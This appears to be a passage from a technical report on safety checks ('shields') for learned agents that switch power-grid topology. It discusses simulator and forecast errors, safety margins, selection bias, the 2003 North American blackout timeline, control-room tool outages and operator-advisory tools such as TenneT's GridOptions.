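The forecast is the most obvious source of error, because checking the next five minutes requires predicted generation and demand. How much a forecast error matters depends on the topology. Suppose plant A in the three-line network is a wind farm that produces 20 MW less than forecast, and plant B makes up the difference. Line B–C then carries about 7 MW more than predicted if line A–B is closed, which adds 0.07 to its loading, and the full 20 MW more if A–B is open, which adds 0.20.

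The estimate of the present state can also be wrong. *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 blackout, explains how a control room forms this estimate. Devices in substations measure voltages, flows and switch positions, and a SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system collects the readings every few seconds or minutes. The readings cover only part of the grid, so a program called a state estimator fits them to a mathematical model and calculates the rest. Contingency analysis, which carries out N-1 checks, starts from this estimate.

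The model needs an accurate record of which lines are in service. In 2003, some companies updated a shared database of outages only once a day. An outdated entry can cause a larger error than a poor forecast. In the earlier example of falling wind, plant B eventually produces 112 MW. If line A–B is open but the model still shows it as closed, the simulated loading of line B–C is 0.97, while the real loading is 1.12.

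DC power flow ignores reactive power, which supports the voltage and takes up line capacity but delivers no energy to customers. A line that carries 90 MW of ordinary power and 40 megavolt-amperes of reactive power has a combined flow of √(90² + 40²), or about 98 megavolt-amperes. If the limit is 100 megavolt-amperes, the DC calculation gives a loading of 0.90 instead of the correct 0.98. If the voltage is also 5% below normal, the current rises and the loading reaches 1.04.

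A learned estimate such as Dogoulis and Cordy's reproduces any error in the simulations it was trained on, and it also makes its own mistakes in unfamiliar states.

Checking line loadings also misses some dangers. Researchers in *InnOpTEM*, a German project on topology actions, found that operators still had to check the proposed actions for busbar faults, short-circuit currents and flows shifted into lower-voltage grids. Splitting a substation changes which equipment a busbar fault would disconnect and how much current a short circuit would draw. A power flow calculation also describes the grid only after it has settled, so it can miss swings in voltage or frequency during the first seconds after a switching action.

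In the 2003 blackout, after one major line in Ohio tripped at 15:05, the grid could no longer withstand certain further outages, even though the loadings on its key lines were within normal ratings. A shield that checked only those loadings would have missed this risk.

Finally, even a perfect simulation leaves out a fault that occurs after the check.

### Which errors Grid2Op reproduces

| Source of error | Does a standard Grid2Op test include it? |
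|---|---|
| Forecast | Yes, as far as the supplied forecasts differ from what follows |
| Estimate of the present state | No, the agent reads the exact state |
| Outdated connection data | No, the agent reads the exact topology |
| DC approximation | Only if the designer uses DC power flow in the check |
| Learned estimate | Yes, but the comparison is with Grid2Op and not with a real grid |
| Voltage problems | Partly, since a collapse may appear as a failed power flow |
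| Swings in the seconds after switching | No, neither the check nor the environment models them |
| Fault after the check | Yes, if the environment has an opponent |

Tests don't reveal several kinds of simulator error because the simulate function and the test environment normally share the same line data, thermal limits and equations. If Grid2Op had the wrong impedance for a line, both calculations would use the same wrong value, and the prediction would still match the result. Malik's shield, for example, checks actions in Grid2Op and is tested there too, with a typical limit of 1.0 and no margin. A good score in this setting shows that the shield's logic works, but it is no evidence that 1.0 would be a safe limit on a real grid.

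A designer could test this by using a different model in the check than in the environment. The check might use line impedances that are a few per cent off, receive topology data one step late, or run DC power flow while the environment runs AC. The DC option is easy to set up because Grid2Op's Simulator accepts another solver.

Few grid studies have done anything similar. Damare and colleagues compared their analytical model with a more detailed microgrid simulator, and Ceusters and colleagues measured the effect of using cruder equipment models in their safety check. Studies of Grid2Op agents usually report scores and survival. Dogoulis and Cordy, for instance, evaluate their agent by reward, steps survived and decision time, so their results do not show how far the estimated loadings were from the simulated ones.

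Investigators of the 2003 blackout spent thousands of hours making a grid model match the conditions at a single moment, 15:05 on the day of the blackout, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force. They started from an existing model of the whole eastern North American grid, with over 43,000 buses (connection points) and 57,600 lines, and adjusted it until its voltages and flows matched recorded values at more than 1,500 places. A control room's model usually covers a smaller area, but its software has to repeat the matching every few minutes.

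### How large a margin to leave

A designer can allow for error by setting the shield's limit below 1.0. Suppose the real loading differs from the prediction by a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.03. The 0.03 is only illustrative, since the right value depends on the grid and on how far ahead the shield looks.

| Predicted loading | Chance that the real loading exceeds 1 |
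|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.04% |
| 0.93 | 1% |
| 0.96 | 9% |
| 0.98 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 50% |

To hold the risk to 1% for any action it accepts, the shield needs a limit of

1 − 2.33 × 0.03 ≈ 0.93

where 2.33 is the number of standard deviations that a normal error exceeds 1% of the time.

The stricter limit rejects every action with a predicted loading between 0.93 and 1.00, which a limit of 1.0 would allow. If the predictions are spread evenly over that range, about 83% of these actions would have been safe, so the shield rejects about five safe actions for every overload it prevents.

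This may be a good trade-off while the grid is healthy and doing nothing does little harm. Once a line is overloaded, the margin makes an absolute limit reject even more helpful actions. A relative test is less affected by error. The shield simulates the proposal and doing nothing with the same forecast, so an error that raises one prediction usually raises the other. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.03 and the two share 90% of the variance, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.013. In the earlier example, the proposal gave 1.03 and doing nothing gave 1.12, a gap nearly seven times that standard deviation.

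The errors do not cancel completely when the topology changes. The missing 20 MW of wind added 0.07 to the loading on B–C with A–B closed and 0.20 with it open. A shield that compared these two topologies would have an error of 0.13 in the difference in loading.

A stress test is another way to build in a margin. An example agent in Grid2Op's documentation raises demand and generation in steps of 1% or 2%, up to 10%, and prefers the action that lets the grid withstand the largest increase without an overload. A second example disconnects each of five chosen lines in turn and counts how many of these outages the grid survives after each action. The documentation recommends stressing the grid in the direction the designer expects the forecast to be wrong.

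That advice matters because a uniform increase adds little. In a DC calculation, raising all generation and demand by 5% raises every line flow by 5%, so the test is equivalent to using a limit of about 0.95. It would not show that opening A–B makes the grid more sensitive to wind. To detect this, the shield would have to simulate lower output from plant A and higher output from plant B.

No reasonable margin covers the error from a badly wrong model. The outdated status of line A–B caused an error of 0.15, or five standard deviations. If errors followed the normal distribution, one that large would occur about once in 3.5 million checks, but on a real grid it could result from one missing update. Margins suit ordinary forecast errors, but a designer needs other safeguards against bad data, such as comparing the model with the latest measurements.

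### Why the best-looking action disappoints

Selection bias is another problem for a shield that simulates many actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted loading. Actions whose loading is underestimated by chance are more likely to be chosen, so the chosen action's real loading tends to be higher than predicted, even if the errors average zero across all the actions.

The table gives the average size of the bias when all the candidates are equally good and each prediction has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The last two columns assume that the candidates' errors share part of their variance, as they do when every simulation uses the same forecast.

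| Candidates simulated | Independent errors | Half the variance shared | 90% of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.075 | 0.053 | 0.024 |
| 2,030 | 0.103 | 0.073 | 0.033 |

Only the part of the simulator's error that differs between actions creates the bias, because an error shared by all actions shifts their predictions by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

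If the errors are independent, the bias can make a safety margin ineffective. Suppose 100 actions would each bring a line exactly to its limit, and each has a 1% chance of a predicted loading below 0.93, the threshold for passing. A shield that checks only one action will accept it 1% of the time, but a shield that can search all 100 has a 63% chance of finding at least one that passes. Stopping at the first action that passes does not lower this chance, because the shield still checks actions until an error makes one pass.

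De Jong and colleagues' Verify agent largely avoids this bias because it simulates only the one action its neural network has chosen. Greedy search is the most exposed to it. Errors in a Grid2Op simulation are probably small and mostly shared, so benchmark scores may overstate how well agents that search through many candidates would perform on real grids.

Errors are likely to be a bigger problem for learned estimates than for power flows, because a neural network can make a different mistake for each action. Dogoulis and Cordy's agent keeps only the actions with the lowest estimates, which favours actions whose estimates are too low. Running a power flow on the final choice would catch many of these underestimates, because it does not share the network's errors.

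When the first simulation is already a power flow, running it again gives the same answer, so the second check has to use something different, such as another forecast or a more detailed model. If the second check shares few errors with the first, its result is close to unbiased, because the shield did not use it to choose the action.

### When the simulator gives no answer

A power flow calculation can also fail to produce a result because the solver's successive approximations do not converge. Grid2Op counts this as a game over, which makes sense if the action caused the failure.

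Sometimes the failure to find a solution signals danger. The investigators of the 2003 blackout simulated the loss of the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio under the conditions just before 15:05. In that simulation, demand around Cleveland and Akron could rise by only about 150 MW, or roughly 2%, before the equations had no solution. The investigators interpreted this as a sign that the voltage might collapse.

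A simulation can also fail for reasons unrelated to the action. De Jong and colleagues excluded three of their 1,000 scenarios because Grid2Op could not solve the power flow, through no fault of the agent. Excluding them is reasonable when comparing agents, but the operator of a real grid cannot skip the periods when the simulator fails.

Simulating the do-nothing action helps separate the two cases. If the simulation has a solution for doing nothing but not for the proposal, the proposal is probably at fault, and the shield should reject it. If it has no solution for either, the data are wrong or the grid is already close to collapse, and the shield has no basis for comparing actions.

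State estimators can fail too, because they must reconcile measurements with a model. If the model shows a line in service when it is out, there may be no estimate that fits both the model and the measurements. This happened on 14 August 2003 at MISO, which coordinated reliability for grids across much of the American Midwest. MISO normally ran its state estimator every five minutes and its contingency analysis less often. It considered both tools still under development.

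| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:15 | The state estimator produces a large mismatch because its model shows a disconnected line as in service |
| 13:07 | After correcting the line's status, an analyst gets good results from both tools but forgets to turn the automatic runs back on |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips |
| 14:40 | MISO discovers that the estimator is not running and restarts it, but it fails to find a solution |
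| 15:05 | FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, loses its Harding–Chamberlin line |
| 15:09 | A MISO operator mistakenly tells an engineer that Stuart–Atlanta is in service |
| 15:29 | MISO calls PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, to check the status of Stuart–Atlanta, and they establish that it has tripped |
| 15:41 | Contingency analysis works again in a manual run |
| 16:04 | Both tools are back in automatic operation, about two minutes before the cascade begins |

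The loss of the Stuart–Atlanta line did not significantly affect flows in FirstEnergy's area. It mattered to the blackout only because the line's wrong status helped disable the estimator. A data error about one line can therefore stop the check for a whole region, including places where that line makes no physical difference.

FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, and its control room lost its alarms at about 14:14. The main alarm server failed, and by 14:54 the backup had failed too. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room understood that the computers were not working properly, and the operators did not know that Harding–Chamberlin had tripped.

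The investigators later ran the missing check by simulating more than 800 possible outages. They found that the grid could withstand all of them just before Harding–Chamberlin tripped, but that immediately afterwards two would have pushed several lines above their emergency ratings. Working tools could therefore have warned operators about an hour before the cascade. The rules at the time required operators to restore a secure state within 30 minutes.

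A shield can also fail without warning. After 13:07, MISO's last good results stayed the same while the grid changed. A shield that used them at 14:30 would have returned a precise loading for a grid that still included the Stuart–Atlanta line, which was out of service by then. To prevent this, a designer can timestamp every input and make the shield reject any calculation based on old data.

### How often control rooms lose their tools

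MISO has since completed the two tools, but such failures still occur. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, tracks losses of energy management systems, the main software in a control room. Its *State of Reliability* (2025) lists 42 of these events in 2024, up from 33 in 2023, although the trend since 2020 is downward. None of the 42 caused a loss of generation, lines or supply to customers.

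Ten of the events in 2024 involved state estimation or contingency analysis, up from six in 2023. The main cause was the modelling of neighbouring grids, which also caused problems in 2003. Many organisations have extended their models to see the effects of outages outside their own areas, so they now rely on more data that another company may fail to update.

Another 27 events involved a complete loss of monitoring or control. Some organisations lost the connection between the control centre running their software and the one where operators were working. In one group of cases, the cause could be as simple as an expired software licence. In another event, staff replaced a failed satellite clock and configured the time signal incorrectly.

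The average outage from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes, and NERC calculates that the systems were available 99.992% of the time, which equals about 42 minutes of lost time per year. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists three more events in the same category on the western North American grid in one quarter. In June 2026, NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced new guidance based on a SCADA failover (a switch to a backup system).

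### What the controller should do without a check

A 77-minute simulator outage spans about 15 five-minute decisions. An overloaded line could trip long before the simulator is running again, so a designer has to decide in advance what the system does without it.

| Default | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Execute the agent's proposals unchecked | It can still relieve an overload | One bad proposal may cause a blackout |
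| Do nothing | It adds no new switching mistakes | Overloads continue until lines trip |
| Follow the last checked plan | Every action in the plan has passed a check | The plan becomes outdated as conditions change |
| Switch to a simple local controller | It needs only local measurements | It cannot see problems elsewhere on the grid |
| Use a second simulator | The check continues | Bad input data can disable both simulators |
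| Hand over to an operator | A person can phone a neighbour and question the data | The operator may have lost the same tools |

In de Jong and colleagues' benchmark tests, an agent that did nothing all day completed 59.80% of days without line outages and 46.57% of days with random outages, while the unchecked neural network completed over 85% in both settings. These results would be a reason to let the network act if the simulation software crashed during an overload but the measurements were still good.

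But the agent in those tests always received correct observations. On a real grid, the bad data that stop a simulator may also reach the agent, which would then propose actions based on a false picture of the grid. When both the agent and the check have failed, it is safer to freeze the agent and alert an operator, who may be able to find the correct information, as MISO eventually did by calling PJM.

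The best default therefore depends on the fault and the state of the grid. If the latest reliable measurements show light loadings, doing nothing gives staff time to repair the simulator. If a line is already overloaded, a stored plan can cover the first few steps, though a half-hour plan would run out well before an average outage ends. A second simulator is useful mainly if it has its own source of data. The controller always needs to raise an alarm when the check stops, because the lack of an alarm was a large part of the problem in 2003.

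### Tools on real grids

*Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) describes how European operators already plan topology actions against a forecast of the grid. European electricity markets mostly don't account for line limits within a trading zone, so the agreed trades can overload lines. Operators look for these overloads in day-ahead and intraday congestion forecasts, then remove them by switching, redispatch or countertrading (trading in the opposite direction). They do much of this work hours in advance, so they have far more time to check an action than an agent with five-minute steps.

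TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, built a tool called GridOptions that recommends topology actions to operators but does not execute them (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024, *GridOptions Tool*). It searches for options by optimising several goals at once, and it uses DC power flow, so its results carry the approximation errors described earlier. The tool's developers and users at TenneT and the software company Artelys wrote the paper with Delft University of Technology.

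*Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that the GridOptions tool covered only eight substations, where even simple switching strategies could reduce line congestion by 10–20%. The paper also describes the tool as too slow for anything closer to real time than day-ahead planning, whereas Viebahn and colleagues include intraday use.

The closest thing to live control by a learned agent is a software prototype in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of the State Grid Corporation of China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* describes the prototype, whose agent tries to keep voltages in range and reduce energy losses without overloading lines. The agent exchanges data with the energy management system every five minutes and needs less than 20 milliseconds to choose an action.

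The developers published these results themselves, and their evidence is numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. Their summary does not make clear whether the control system carried out the agent's actions automatically, or whether a separate shield checked them. *Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Autonomous Voltage Control for Power Grid Operations*, a letter on a related system called Grid Mind, is similarly ambiguous. It describes the agent as autonomous and closed-loop, meaning that measurements feed straight back into its decisions, but also as a support for human operators. A system described as "deployed" or "autonomous" may therefore still need approval before it acts.

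The table compares these systems with two others that leave the decision to an operator: the group of methods from the German project, and a demonstration in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* that searches for remedies once the grid is unsafe.

| System | Setting | Who carries out the action | What is checked | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
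| Jiangsu voltage agent | Prototype in a control centre, every five minutes | Unclear | Voltages, losses and line limits, in numerical studies | Its developers |
| GridOptions | Day-ahead and intraday planning at TenneT | The operator | Congestion, using DC power flow | TenneT and its partners |
| InnOpTEM methods | Research project on congestion management | The operator | Congestion, with further technical checks by operators | The project team |
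| AlphaZero assistant | Real-time demonstration | The operator | Congestion and a contingency analysis of each resulting state | Its developers |

None of these accounts shows that a learned agent has executed topology actions on a live transmission grid without an operator's approval. In the advisory tools, the operator fills the shield's role of checking proposed actions, and can reject one for reasons that a simulation of line loading would not reveal.

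Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) try to write those reasons down in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*. The researchers come from the grid operator TenneT, the Belgian and German grid operator Elia Group, and a German research centre. The team showed operators proposed topologies and asked whether the operators would switch to them and, if not, why. It then turned the answers into constraints that software can apply, so that the automatic check includes part of the operators' judgement.

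Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, describe a day-ahead planner whose search takes into account the worst line loading under N-1, the number of switching actions, how far the grid departs from its reference topology and how long it stays away from it. A Grid2Op score gives little direct weight to the last three, although operators may reject a plan because of any of them.

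Automatic execution is easier to find at a much smaller scale, such as the single test home in the 2024 home-energy study.
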